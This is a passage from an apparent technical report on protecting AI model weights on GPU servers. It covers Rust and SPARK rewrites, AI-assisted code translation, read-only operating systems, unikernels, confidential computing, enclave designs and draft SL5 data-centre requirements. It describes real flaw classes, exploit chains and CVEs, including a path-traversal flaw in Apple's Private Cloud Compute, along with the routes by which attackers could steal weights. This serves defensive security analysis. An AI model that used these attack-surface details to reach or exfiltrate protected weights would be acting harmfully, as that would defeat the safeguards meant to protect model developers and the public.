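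These are sensible places to start because they are small and much else depends on them. The boot code controls which firmware the GPU will accept, so a flaw there could let an attacker replace the rest of the firmware. AdaCore's *NVIDIA Using RecordFlux and SPARK to Implement SPDM for Secure Computing* describes another suitable target, a library for SPDM, the protocol that a device uses to give evidence of its identity and firmware. The library must parse messages from outside the device, which C programs often do badly.

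NVIDIA uses SPARK only for selected firmware modules, according to AdaCore's *Proving Safety at Scale* (2025), a summary of a talk by two NVIDIA engineers. These modules can call C code. The tools prove that the SPARK code makes each call correctly, but they can't prove anything about what the C code does, so engineers have to test it. AdaCore doesn't say how much of the firmware is in SPARK, but NVIDIA's teams mostly choose small codebases for it, so much of the 62 MB of GSP firmware is probably still in C or C++.

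### The falling cost of translation

Google could leave its old C++ in place because flaws in any one part of Android rarely expose the whole system. Leaving old C code in place is riskier for an operator guarding model weights, because a single flaw in it may be enough to expose them. In a keynote on DARPA's TRACTOR programme, Wallach (2026) called a full rewrite of old C software in Rust too expensive. DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust* describes TRACTOR's goal as automating the translation and producing code as good as a skilled Rust programmer would write.

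Several months later, AI had made at least some rewrites affordable. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to Rust from Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer, much like C. Sumner supervised about 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude at a time as they rewrote 535,496 lines of Zig, and the Rust version was ready to merge after 11 days. The AI cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner, who works for Anthropic, estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

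The copies worked in small groups. One translated a file, two others looked for mistakes in the translation, and another applied the corrections. At one stage the Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and the copies worked through them. Bun's tests were written in a third language, so they could run unchanged on the new version. On Linux they made more than 1.3 million checks. The port still introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed.

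One of those bugs was an off-by-one error, a write one place past the end of a list, which the port copied from the Zig code. The Zig version for Linux and macOS ran without bounds checks, so the write would have corrupted memory there, whereas the Rust version stopped with an error.

Bun's port cost about 31 cents per line of Zig. At that rate, translating NVIDIA's kernel driver would cost about $360,000, and translating all 26.6 million lines of C in Linux about $8 million. Both figures are probably too low. Bun had an excellent set of tests that ran on ordinary computers, while a GPU driver needs testing on every model of GPU it supports, and many of its worst bugs depend on timing. But a laboratory that spends billions on training could afford many times these amounts.

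The TRACTOR team at Intel used AI to translate a command-line version of Git, about 112,000 lines of C, for roughly $2,500 (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026, *IDEAS for TRACTOR*). Their system bans unsafe code and retries each piece until it compiles. The result compiled but mostly didn't work. Some commands crashed at once, and the AI had left several file functions as empty placeholders. A developer working with an AI assistant then got the main commands running in eight hours, for another $6.50.

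The system did better on DARPA's own test projects, which have 150 to 3,000 lines each. With the better of two models, 75 of 80 translations passed every test. Arvinte and Cornelius still list low-level firmware as an open challenge, and firmware is the hardest layer of a GPU server for outsiders to rewrite.

### Flaws that have nothing to do with memory

A perfect translation into Rust keeps the original program's logic errors. Memory corruption accounted for roughly 35 per cent of the 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, according to Charrier and colleagues. The rest included flaws that let attackers' input run as commands, faulty checks on logins and permissions, and designs that were insecure even when the code worked as intended.

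Several of the worst flaws in AI software were not memory errors, including Ray's lack of authentication and the two flaws in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. The pickle flaws in vLLM and SGLang were in Python, which is already memory-safe.

The 35 per cent figure probably understates the benefit for kernels and drivers. It covers all kinds of products, and nearly half of the 90 flaws were in business software and equipment, where simpler mistakes are common. Charrier and colleagues note that use-after-free flaws remained a leading problem in operating-system kernels. Arvinte and Cornelius attribute up to 70 per cent of high-severity vulnerabilities to memory errors.

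Removing 70 per cent of usable flaws would not be enough for a large system. The PyTorch core and NVIDIA's kernel driver together have about 2.1 million lines, or about 21 usable flaws at the illustrative density of one per 100,000 lines. If a rewrite removed 70 per cent of them, about six would remain, and the chance of having none would be 0.2 per cent. Google's thousandfold improvement applies only to memory flaws, so the number of other flaws limits how much a rewrite can help. In a 20,000-line component, the same rewrite would raise the chance of having no usable flaw from 82 to 94 per cent.

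A rewrite is more likely to break an exploit chain than a single exploit, because a chain fails if any of its flaws is removed. If a chain needs three flaws, and each independently has a 35 per cent chance of being a memory-safety flaw, about 27 per cent of such chains would survive a rewrite of all the software involved. A state with a large stockpile could rebuild some of the broken chains using different flaws, but it would have fewer to choose from.

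### Unsafe code at the edge of the hardware

Rust programmers have to put operations that the compiler can't check in blocks marked "unsafe", where they can use raw memory addresses but are responsible for using them correctly. A GPU driver can't avoid such operations. For example, it gives the GPU the address of a buffer in the host's memory and tells it to write results there. If the driver frees the buffer before the GPU has finished, the GPU writes into memory that now belongs to something else. The compiler can't catch this use-after-free because it checks only the driver's code, not what the GPU writes.

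The Bun port nearly shipped with a flaw of this type. The code compiled without errors, but it gave a C library the address of a block of memory to use later, and Rust freed that memory as soon as the surrounding code finished. One of the AI reviewers caught the flaw. About 4 per cent of Bun's Rust code is in unsafe blocks, mostly because Bun still depends on C and C++ libraries.

Android's Rust has the same proportion of unsafe code, which comes to 200,000 lines. If those lines had memory-safety flaws at the same rate as Android's C and C++, they would contain about 200, yet Google has found only one potential flaw in all its Rust. Vander Stoep suggests that unsafe code gets closer review, and that most of Rust's checks still apply inside an unsafe block. Programmers also tend to wrap each block in a small interface that the rest of the program can use safely, so a reviewer has to study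 only a little code at a time.

The one potential flaw was an overflow in an image-decoding library (CVE-2025-48530). Android's memory allocator would have made it unexploitable, because it surrounds large blocks with inaccessible memory, and an overflow into that memory crashes the program. Such defences still matter in Rust programs, as do hardware checks on memory use such as memory tagging and CHERI.

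Linux's Rust code received its first entry in the public catalogue of flaws in December 2025 (CVE-2025-68260). It's FOSS's *The First Rust CVE in Linux Kernel Only Makes Your System Crash* explains that the flaw was in the Rust version of Binder, the driver through which Android programs communicate. Two parts of the driver could change the same list at once and crash the system. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux maintainer who posts as gregkh, noted that the kernel's C code received 159 entries the same day, but this isn't a fair comparison of rates because Linux has vastly more C than Rust. Other programmers replying traced the flaw to an unsafe block whose safety depended on what was happening to other lists, which the compiler could not check.

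*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model found flaws in every major operating system and in a virtual machine monitor, the program that runs virtual machines on a host. The monitor flaw is more worrying for anyone who relies on isolation. The monitor was written in a memory-safe language, but an unsafe operation in it contained an out-of-bounds write that let a malicious virtual machine alter the monitor's memory on the host. The model could easily have used the flaw to crash the host, but it failed to build a working exploit that did more.

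That failure is mild evidence in Rust's favour, though a state could combine the flaw with others or try a stronger model on it. The discovery also shows attackers where to look. A search for the word "unsafe" finds every such block in a Rust program, and defenders can use the same search to decide what to review. At 4 per cent, a million-line Rust driver would have about 40,000 lines in unsafe blocks. Proving them all correct by seL4's methods would be far too expensive, but a determined team could review them by hand.

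### Code that runs on the GPU

None of these projects changes the GPU kernels that do the model's arithmetic. A GPU kernel is a short routine, such as a matrix multiplication, that thousands of GPU threads run at the same time, and is different from an operating system kernel. Most GPU kernels are written in CUDA C++, which, like ordinary C++, does not check memory accesses. A GPU kernel that calculates a wrong memory address can read or overwrite other data in GPU memory, which also holds the weights.

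An outsider who can only send text would have to find an input, perhaps one of unusual length, that triggers an exploitable bug in a GPU kernel. A researcher who can submit new GPU kernels doesn't need a bug if the program running them has access to the weights. Checking every memory access would slow down the code that developers work hardest to speed up, so they have a strong reason to leave the checks out. Many of the most heavily used GPU kernels are in NVIDIA's closed-source libraries cuBLAS and cuDNN, so only NVIDIA could rewrite them.

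## Deleting code: minimal, immutable operating systems and unikernels for GPU nodes

Deleting code removes every flaw in it, including any that a state has stockpiled, and nobody has to review or patch that code again. By contrast, rewriting a program in Rust preserves its logic errors, and proving it correct doesn't rule out flaws in whatever the proof assumed. Deletion is also comparatively easy, since an operator can leave a package out of a server's image without understanding how it works.

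Deleting code improves security only if an attacker could have reached it. On Linux, reachable code can include code the operator never meant to use, because the kernel can load modules on demand, and a program that tries to use an obscure file system may trigger this. Removing ordinary tools also helps, because an intruder can use a shell, a package manager and a compiler to explore the machine and install more software.

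### Read-only operating systems

Bottlerocket, AWS's open-source Linux system for running containers, comes without a shell or interpreters, according to its *Security Features* document. It also has no package manager, so administrators don't update programs one at a time. Instead, AWS builds a complete disk image for each update, and each machine switches to the new image and restarts.

The machine can check that nobody has altered the image. With verified boot, the firmware starts only a boot loader with a valid signature, and the boot loader checks the kernel in the same way. The kernel then checks the files with a Linux feature called dm-verity. Whoever builds the image divides it into 4-kilobyte blocks and calculates a hash, a short fingerprint, of each. They then group the hashes into blocks and hash those, repeating this until a single root hash remains. A one-gigabyte image has 262,144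 blocks and three levels of hashes below the root. Whenever the kernel reads a block, it checks the block against this tree, so changing even one byte causes an error.

Some storage has to stay writable. Bottlerocket's *Restricted Filesystem* lists uses such as logs, container images and configuration files, and notes that some of this storage lasts only until the next restart. AWS also describes a lockdown feature that can stop an intruder from loading unsigned kernel modules.

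GPU drivers are hard to add to such a system because the kernel part of the driver has to match the kernel exactly. AWS therefore publishes separate Bottlerocket variants for different accelerators. An operator who needs a newer NVIDIA driver may have to build a custom image, according to AWS's *Build a custom Bottlerocket AMI variant for Amazon EKS*. Talos, a similar system that administrators control only through an API, adds the driver to the image as a "system extension". Flatcar, which keeps a shell, can load the driver from a separate read-only extension image. All three methods install the same driver, which has about a million lines of code.

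Removing code from the host also doesn't remove it from the containers. If an operator removes the Python interpreter from the host and then starts a typical serving container, which runs on Python, the interpreter is back on the machine, alongside the weights. To protect the weights, the operator has to trim the container as strictly as the host.

### What a restart removes

A read-only system mainly makes it harder for an intruder to stay. Bottlerocket's developers rank this first among their security goals, ahead of limiting the damage from flaws. An attacker who breaks in can still change memory, but a restart wipes those changes and returns the system files to a known state. The operator can also check thousands of servers against one root hash, whereas servers updated by hand gradually come to differ.

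Restarting a node doesn't fix the flaws in its remaining code, so the same exploit works again. The attacker may not need to stay long, since a fast network card can send out a whole model in under a minute. Firmware is another gap, and Guo and Tomlinson warn that malicious code there can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk.

Restarts help more if the operator also limits outgoing data. If a rate-limited output guard means that stealing the weights through one server takes three years, and the operator restarts that server every day, the attacker has to break in about 1,100 times. Spreading the theft over a thousand servers would be much faster, but it would still take at least a thousand break-ins, and each one gives the operator another chance to notice the exploit.

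### Trimming the Linux kernel

Bottlerocket, Talos and Flatcar all run on Linux, so several research groups have tried to remove the parts of the kernel that a given server doesn't need. *KASR* (2018) does this while the kernel is running. It first takes away permission to execute any page of kernel code that the server's programs don't use, then removes code needed only at certain times, such as start-up. The first step cut the kernel's attack surface, measured as the amount of code that could still run, by about 54 per cent, and the two steps together cut it by 64 per cent.

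KASR had a smaller effect on known flaws. The researchers found 14 recent flaws in code that the kernel had loaded in all five of their test cases. KASR removed about 40 per cent of them, including one in eCryptfs, a file system that none of the test programs used (CVE-2016-1583). At that rate, a kernel with ten usable flaws would still have six, but with a sample of only 14, the true share removed could easily be anywhere from 20 to 70 per cent.

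Operators can also leave code out when they build the kernel by switching off some of its thousands of options, but it is hard to know which options matter. *Inferring 1-Minimal Trigger Configurations for Assessing Linux Kernel CVE Triggerability* (2026) looks for the set of options that each of 88 known flaws needs, such that removing any one option makes the flaw impossible to trigger. A vendor can then compare this set with its own kernel's configuration.

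Linux's build system silently switches off any option whose prerequisites are missing. As a result, when the researchers switched on only the options linked to each flaw, the build produced the intended configuration for just 55 of the 88 flaws. Adding the prerequisites raised the number to 85. An operator can use this method to check whether a newly announced flaw affects a trimmed kernel, but can't use it for zero-days because it requires a known flaw.

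*MultiK* (2019) points out two more problems with trimming by build option. The lists of required options go out of date as applications and the kernel change, and a kernel that serves many applications has to keep the code that any of them needs. Trimming therefore suits a server that runs one fixed inference program far better than a training cluster on which researchers change the code every day.

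A third method blocks the system calls, or requests to the kernel, that a program doesn't need. Linux has more than 300, and most programs use far fewer. Analysing a program's code tends to overestimate which ones it needs, because the analysis often can't tell which function an indirect call will reach. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) therefore checks the uncertain system calls by running the program, and blocks those it doesn't use.

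On a GPU server, this method protects almost everything except the GPU driver. Programs send commands to the driver mainly through one system call, ioctl, which carries whatever message the driver expects. The operator can't block ioctl without disabling the GPU, so the driver's many commands stay reachable unless the operator also filters the messages ioctl carries.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

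Private Cloud Compute is the most thorough deployed example of this approach. Apple announced it in June 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the servers' operating system as a hardened subset of the foundations of iOS and macOS. Apple left out remote shells, debugging tools and general-purpose logging, so its staff cannot log in to a server even during an outage. Only log entries and measurements that Apple specified in advance can leave the machine.

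The servers run only programs on a list that Apple has signed. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, loads the list so that it cannot be changed while the server is running. Programs also cannot generate new machine code as they run. Many serving engines now generate some of their GPU routines on the server, so an operator who wanted an equally strict GPU server would have to compile all of them in advance.

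Apple publishes the software image for every production version and records hashes of its code in a public log that nobody can edit undetected. Before sending a request, an iPhone obtains an attestation, which is evidence, signed by the server's hardware, of what software the server has loaded. The iPhone then encrypts the request so that only servers whose software matches the log can read it. A laboratory could use the same check to protect weights by releasing the decryption key only to a machine that has loaded an approved image.

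PCC protects users' requests, though, and some of its defences would not carry over to weights. Each iPhone encrypts its request for a small group of servers, so an attacker who takes over one server can read only a small portion of all requests. But every server that runs the model needs the weights, so if the model fits on one server, an attacker who takes over any one of them can get all the weights.

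In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that PCC would also run on NVIDIA GPUs in Google's data centres. The hardware can shield a virtual machine from the host's software, but Apple chose not to rely on that alone. It counts everything from the firmware and both operating systems to the application as part of the trusted computing base, and promises to publish all the binaries. According to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), Apple and Google built an open-source host system for this deployment so that outsiders could inspect it. This makes the software easier to check, but it does not shrink the NVIDIA driver that comes with the GPUs.

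### What outside researchers found in PCC

Apple invited researchers to attack PCC by releasing a version they can run on a Mac, along with some of the source code. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* offered up to $1 million to anyone who could remotely run code on PCC with whatever privileges they chose.

Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a serious flaw (CVE-2026-20685) that one of the security company's researchers found this way. The flaw was in darwin-init, the first ordinary program to run when a PCC server starts, which downloads the rest of the system in archives and unpacks them as root. For some types of archive, darwin-init added each file's name to the destination folder's path without checking it. A name with enough ".." steps, which each mean "go up one folder", could therefore put a file outside the destination folder. The function that should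 have checked the configuration was empty, and the hash that would have exposed a tampered archive was optional. In Apple's test environment, the researcher wrote files as root and redirected the server's telemetry, including data about inference, to an outside machine.

An ordinary user could not have done this, because the attacker has to supply the server's configuration. MITRE's entry for the flaw, *CVE-2026-20685*, describes an attacker "in a privileged network position". Apple has fixed the flaw and paid $150,000, the most it had offered in 2024 for an attack on users' data from such a position.

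Neither deleting code nor using a memory-safe language would have prevented this flaw. The faulty code was written in Swift, which is memory-safe, but it contained a logic error. Apple could not have deleted darwin-init, because a system delivered as whole images needs a program to install them. That program runs with full privileges before most other defences start, so an operator who deletes nearly everything else should review it especially carefully.

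Checking what a published image does is also hard. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) notes that outsiders cannot rebuild Apple's images from source to confirm that the two match. In the source code, the server checks the signature on a token showing that a device may use the service, but the real servers accepted tokens whose signatures the researchers had overwritten with zeros. A second kind of token, meant for a single request, worked between two and five times. These errors didn't let strangers in, since every request still needed a valid token of the second kind. But they illustrate a limit of attestation, which can prove which program a server has loaded but not that the program makes every check its source code describes.

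### Unikernels and the GPU driver

A unikernel takes deletion further by linking one application and the operating-system functions it needs into a single image, which usually runs as a virtual machine. Unikraft divides the operating system into small libraries so developers can include only the ones they need. Nanos runs one Linux program and has no shell, no user accounts and no way to start a second program, so an intruder can't launch their own tools.

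Most unikernels also remove the barrier between the application and the kernel, so a flaw in the application gives an attacker control of the whole virtual machine. This would be a serious drawback on many servers, but it matters less for protecting model weights, because the serving engine can already read them.

The GPU is the main obstacle to using a unikernel on these nodes. CUDA programs depend on NVIDIA's closed user-mode driver, which is compiled for Linux. The driver opens Linux device files, sends commands through ioctl and maps GPU memory into its own process, so a unikernel has to imitate these Linux interfaces closely. The unikernel also needs a version of the kernel driver, which is far larger than a typical unikernel and relies on Linux for memory management and many other functions.

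One solution is to port the kernel driver. NVIDIA keeps most of its open-source driver separate from the layer that connects it to Linux, so developers can replace that layer and reuse the rest. The company behind Nanos has done this. A port should reduce speed very little because it adds no step between the program and the GPU, but developers have to update it as NVIDIA releases new drivers.

The port moves the whole driver into the unikernel, where no barrier separates it from the application. Even if the rest of the operating system were removed, the roughly two million lines of NVIDIA's kernel driver and PyTorch's core would remain. *Unikernel Linux (UKL)* (2022) instead builds the unikernel from Linux itself. That should make the driver easier to support, but it removes much less code.

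### Sending CUDA calls to another machine

The other solution is to leave the driver on a separate GPU server. *Multi-Tenant Virtual GPUs for Optimising Performance of a Financial Risk Application* (2016) describes one such system, rCUDA. A replacement library on the client machine intercepts the program's CUDA calls and sends them over the network. A program on the GPU server carries out each call and reports whether it succeeded. The client needs no GPU driver, so it could be a very small unikernel.

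Forwarding slows programs down, even within one machine. *CRUM* (2018) passes CUDA calls to a separate process on the same computer so that it can save a running program and restart it later. *CRAC* (2020), a rival system, reports that this slows programs by 6 per cent, rising to as much as 12. Programs that run many short GPU routines slow down the most, and generating text one token at a time involves many short routines.

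A network adds more delay. If producing one token takes 1,000 CUDA calls and each waits 10 microseconds for a reply, the waiting adds 10 milliseconds per token. A server that otherwise needs 20 milliseconds per token would then need 30. Developers can avoid much of this delay by recording a sequence of GPU routines and starting it with one call.

Forwarding systems also have trouble keeping up with NVIDIA's CUDA releases. According to the CRUM paper, several early systems stopped working when CUDA 4 changed how programs address GPU memory in 2011. Of the three systems compared in the 2016 paper, one supported CUDA 6.5, but the others had reached only versions 4.1 and 2.3.

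The bigger problem for protecting weights is that forwarding leaves the driver in the trusted code base. The weights have to be in the GPU's memory, so the GPU server still needs NVIDIA's driver and, in practice, Linux. It also runs a new program that accepts complicated messages from the network. The client remains trusted too, because an attacker who took it over could request the weights using the CUDA call that copies GPU memory back to the program.

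The GPU server could refuse that call, but the client could still send a GPU routine that disguised the weights as ordinary results. To take the client out of the trusted code base, the operator would have to make the server accept and return only token numbers instead of accepting CUDA calls. The model's code would then have to run on the GPU server, along with whatever parts of PyTorch it needs.

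## Keeping most of the stack away from plaintext weights

An operator can also leave most of the software stack as it is and keep plaintext weights away from it. A storage system that holds only encrypted files can have many flaws without exposing the model, and so can a scheduler that only passes on requests. Neither is then part of the trusted code base. This approach removes a lot of code from the trusted code base at once, because nobody has to prove correct, rewrite or delete code that handles only encrypted data.

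Some software still has to decrypt the weights and compute with them. Most designs run this software in a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, which the hardware shields from the rest of the machine, including the host's operating system. The protection this gives against a stockpile of exploits depends largely on how much code runs inside the enclave.

### From an encrypted file to a running model

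Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a reference design for serving a model on machines that its developer doesn't have to trust. Pattern Labs is an AI security company. The weights get from storage to a running model in five steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key, then encrypts the data key with a second key that never leaves a key-management service.
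2. A program on the host starts an enclave containing a loader, which can fetch, decrypt and run a model. The loader holds no secrets of its own, so anyone may inspect its source code.
3. The hardware calculates a hash of the enclave's code. The loader creates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private, and the hardware signs an attestation containing the hash and the public key.
4. The key-management service checks the signature and compares the hash with its list of approved images. If they match, it decrypts the data key and returns it, encrypted with the loader's public key.
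5. The loader recovers the data key, decrypts the weights and starts answering requests.

The host's software carries all these messages but cannot read the data key. The signed attestation must contain the public key, because otherwise the host could pair a genuine attestation with its own public key and forward both.

An attacker who controls the orchestrator gains much less under this design. Any unapproved program they started would have the wrong hash, so the key-management service would not give it the key and they would have only ciphertext. They could still shut the service down, or start the approved image with hostile settings. The hash therefore has to cover the start-up settings as well as the code, and the image must not let anyone open a shell or attach a debugger.

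Much of the risk moves to the key-management service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over a developer's administrator account at a cloud provider. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits the policy on the decryption key to add their own account, and decrypts the weights without accessing an enclave. A developer can avoid this by running the service on its own machine, but it then has to write the code that validates attestations, which is easy to get wrong. For SL4 and SL5, RAND calls for the key to stay inside the TEE. The key-management service then has to run there too, which adds its code to the trusted code base.

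The list of approved images also needs upkeep. If a developer fixes a flaw in the loader but leaves the old version on the list, an attacker can start the old version, exploit the flaw and obtain the key. Removing old versions from the list stops this attack but not one that uses a zero-day in the current version.

### Walls around untrusted code

An enclave protects the program inside it from the host. Operators also need sandboxes to protect the host from untrusted programs. They might sandbox the gateway, the decoders that open uploaded files, or model-written code. Common sandboxes differ in how much of the NVIDIA driver they expose.

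| Sandbox | What separates the program from the host | What a program with a GPU can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | Features of the host's own Linux kernel | The host's NVIDIA kernel driver |
| gVisor | A second kernel, running as an ordinary program, that handles most system calls itself | The host's NVIDIA kernel driver, through a list of permitted commands |
| Kata Containers | A virtual machine with its own Linux kernel | A driver inside the virtual machine, and the GPU with its firmware |
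| Small virtual machine such as Firecracker | A virtual machine with very few emulated devices | Nothing in the original design, which has no GPU |

gVisor, which Google developed, makes it hard for a program to reach flaws in Linux's file systems or network code. It can't imitate a GPU, though, so it passes the commands that CUDA needs to the host's driver. A flaw like the use-after-free that Quarkslab found stays within reach unless the command that triggers it is missing from gVisor's list.

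Kata Containers can give a virtual machine a whole GPU, and NVIDIA's kernel driver then runs inside that machine. An attacker who exploits the driver controls only the guest's kernel and still has to escape to the host through the hypervisor or the GPU. This isolation also depends on the operator configuring the IOMMU correctly.

Firecracker doesn't give its virtual machines a GPU, but gateways, schedulers and file decoders don't need one. An operator can run them in these small virtual machines, or on separate computers, without exposing any of the GPU driver to them. This isolation can still fail. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the same general type of program as Firecracker.

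None of these sandboxes protects the weights from the serving engine, because the engine and the weights are in the same sandbox. The host can also read everything inside. To prevent this, an operator needs hardware support in both the CPU and the GPU.

### Confidential computing on NVIDIA's GPUs

NVIDIA introduced GPU confidential computing with its Hopper generation. It extends the protection of a confidential virtual machine, which the hypervisor can't read, to the GPU. Gu and colleagues, from IBM and Ohio State University, modified the open kernel driver, observed its behavior on Hopper's H100, and worked out from this what the GPU does as part of that protection.

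The GPU sets aside most of its memory, for example 90 per cent, as a protected region that the host cannot read. The driver in the guest and the GPU's control processor then establish a master secret and derive 44 separate keys from it for different kinds of traffic. To send weights to the GPU, software in the guest encrypts them and puts the ciphertext in a staging buffer in ordinary memory, which the host can read. The GPU copies the ciphertext and decrypts it into the protected region. The weights are in plaintext inside that region, and NVIDIA relies on blocking access to them. Its threat model excludes attackers who open the chip's package.

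The GPU also provides a signed attestation report with 64 records of its firmware and settings. Before using the GPU, the guest can check these records against reference values that NVIDIA publishes.

Gu and colleagues also measured what the host can still see by reading the whole 16-megabyte range of addresses through which a host controls an H100. With confidential computing off, 7.94 per cent of the locations returned a non-zero value. Turning it on reduced this to 0.02 per cent, or 1,042 locations, whose purpose only NVIDIA knows. The host could also read the headers of messages between the driver and the GPU, and time the transfers, which took longer for larger blocks. These leaks reveal something about the work in progress, but are far from revealing the weights.

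The bigger limitation was scale. The software they tested in 2025 supported only one GPU per confidential virtual machine, but a two-terabyte model needs at least 25 H100s, which are Hopper GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. They expected traffic between Hopper GPUs to stay unencrypted even after NVIDIA lifted the one-GPU limit. They expected Blackwell, the next generation, to encrypt that traffic and to let the GPU read the guest's private memory directly, without a staging buffer. NVIDIA says Rubin, Blackwell's successor, extends the protection across a whole rack of CPUs and GPUs.

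### What stays trusted inside the virtual machine

Each generation excludes the host's software and the hypervisor from the trusted code base, but in the usual design everything in the guest stays trusted. The guest's Linux kernel can read all of the guest's memory. NVIDIA's kernel driver holds the master secret, and the closed user-mode driver requests keys from it. PyTorch and the serving engine handle the weights directly. SGLang, PyTorch's core and the kernel driver together come to about 2.4 million lines, not counting Linux.

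Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a flaw in any software running in the enclave, such as Linux, Docker or PyTorch, endangers the enclave. Making the whole virtual machine the enclave lets existing programs run unchanged, but it brings the operating system inside. They advise starting from an empty container image and adding only the libraries that the loader needs.

Confidential computing wouldn't stop an attack through flaws like the chain Wiz found in NVIDIA's Triton server, because the serving engine is allowed to read the weights. Attestation wouldn't reveal the break-in either, since the hardware hashes the code when the enclave starts, before the attacker takes over.

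With confidential computing, an exploit for the hypervisor, the management controller or the NVIDIA Container Toolkit on the host would no longer expose the weights by itself. This may be enough for a cloud customer who mainly distrusts the provider, but a laboratory that expects attacks through the serving engine gains less.

It also gives the attacker a new place to attack from. Software in the guest has to treat the host as hostile, though much of it was written for machines where the host could be trusted. For example, when the loader contacts the key-management service, a compromised host can pose as the server and send malformed replies. A parsing error in the loader's network code could then let the attacker into the enclave.

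### Designs that remove the driver from trust

Researchers have proposed several designs that require trusting less software. Volos and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the University of Lisbon published one of the earliest.

A GPU driver normally controls which memory each program can use, so a malicious driver can map a victim's memory into another program and read it there. *Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) removes this control. The driver still chooses which memory to allocate, but it must request the change through the GPU's command processor, which records the owner of each page and rejects any request that would share a protected one. The application and the CUDA runtime remain trusted and run inside an enclave on the CPU.

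NVIDIA's GPUs had no such command processor, so Volos and colleagues emulated it. Their three test programs ran 17 to 33 per cent slower, mostly because of encryption, and the 17 per cent figure would require an extra hardware unit to decrypt commands. The neural networks tested were tiny by current standards, and small networks slow down more because they spend less time computing between encrypted messages.

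*Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) checks GPU code before it runs, which avoids the need for new GPU hardware. Suppose a GPU routine uses 65,536 threads, and thread i writes four bytes at address b + 4i. The routine can then write only to the 262,144 bytes that start at b. Honeycomb's validator works out such ranges from the compiled code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. It accepts a routine only if every access stays within the memory the routine is allowed to use. The validator can't predict an address that depends on a value read from memory, so the developer has to add a runtime check.

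The validator works well on neural networks because they spend most of their running time on matrix multiplication, which accesses memory in very regular patterns. The language model BERT needed no added checks and ran about 2 per cent slower. Training a small GPT model was not measurably slower, though its sorting routines needed added checks. The worst case, an image-processing program, ran 27 per cent slower. Both language models had under 130 million parameters, and the tests used a single AMD graphics card.

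Honeycomb uses two small monitors to avoid having to trust the operating system and the GPU driver. One sits between the application and the GPU and lets through only validated routines. The other sits beneath the driver and stops the driver from giving one application's memory to another. The monitors, validator and supporting code total about 82,000 lines, compared with 1.5 million for Linux and its AMD driver and another 397,000 for AMD's user-mode software. If there were one usable flaw per 100,000 lines on average, Honeycomb would have about a 44 per cent chance of containing none, while the software it replaces would contain about 19.

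That comparison overstates what a laboratory would gain. Mai and colleagues designed Honeycomb to protect applications from each other, so their count leaves out the application. If the application is a serving engine built on PyTorch, it has far more code than Honeycomb and can still read the weights. The validator wouldn't stop the engine from leaking them, because a routine that copies the weights into the engine's own output buffer uses only memory the engine is allowed to access.

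*Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) goes furthest, trusting nothing on the host, not even a CPU enclave, and relying only on the accelerator, a Huawei Ascend 910A. PyTorch and the driver run on the untrusted host, which passes the encrypted model and encrypted prompts to the chip. When the host tells the chip to run the model, the chip's firmware removes the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting the model. It encrypts the results before letting the host read them.

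The design slowed an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by 0.028 per cent with an input of about 2,000 tokens, and a 125-million-parameter model by 0.91 per cent. With an input of only 50 tokens, the small model ran 16 per cent slower. The slowdown comes mainly from decrypting the input and encrypting the output, which take little time compared with a large model's calculations. Dhar and colleagues tested only single chips with 32 gigabytes of memory, and a frontier model would need many mutually trusted chips.

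| Design | What it excludes | What stays trusted | Trusted lines | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper, usual design | Host software and hypervisor | Guest Linux, drivers, PyTorch, serving engine, GPU firmware | Millions | — |
| Graviton | Also the guest's operating system and kernel driver | Application and CUDA runtime in a CPU enclave, GPU firmware | — | 17–33%, emulated |
| Honeycomb | Operating system and drivers | Monitors, validator, application, GPU firmware | About 82,000, without the application and firmware | 0–2% for language models, up to 27% for other programs |
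| Ascend-CC | All host software, including PyTorch | Accelerator firmware and the model's compiled routines | — | Under 1% with long inputs |

Ascend-CC comes closest to keeping a large stack from endangering the weights, but it still relies on nontrivial firmware, including a minimal Linux kernel and code for scheduling, memory management and encryption. The compiled routines that do the model's arithmetic must also be correct, because they work on plaintext weights. Someone has to compile them beforehand on a trusted machine, so the compiler must be trusted too.

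All three research designs leave side channels, such as the time an operation takes, out of scope. *Telekine* (Hunt, Jia and colleagues) criticises earlier proposals for this omission and demonstrates a side-channel attack.

### Weight Enclaves and signed code

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turn these ideas into draft requirements for whole data centres. They work for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI developers to be able to reach RAND's top security level by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from several leading laboratories contributed to the draft.

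The draft describes a network with no outside connections. Within it, more isolated areas called Weight Enclaves contain every system with direct access to the weights, including those for training, fine-tuning and serving models and for studying their internals. A Weight Enclave is part of a building rather than an area of a chip's memory, but the draft also calls for accelerators that shut out their host computers, much as Ascend-CC does. Thiergart and colleagues consider Blackwell inadequate on this point because it depends on a TEE in the CPU to isolate memory and verify code.

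Weight Enclaves may contain only necessary software that the developer has tested and signed. Researchers may not write and run code interactively there. Other work happens elsewhere on the closed network, including experiments that AI models design and run themselves, in confined environments without the weights. This addresses the problem that researchers change training code daily, but each change to code that touches the weights must first be tested and signed. The draft sets no limit on how many lines of code a Weight Enclave may contain, and a training stack could still bring in millions.

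### Composition attacks

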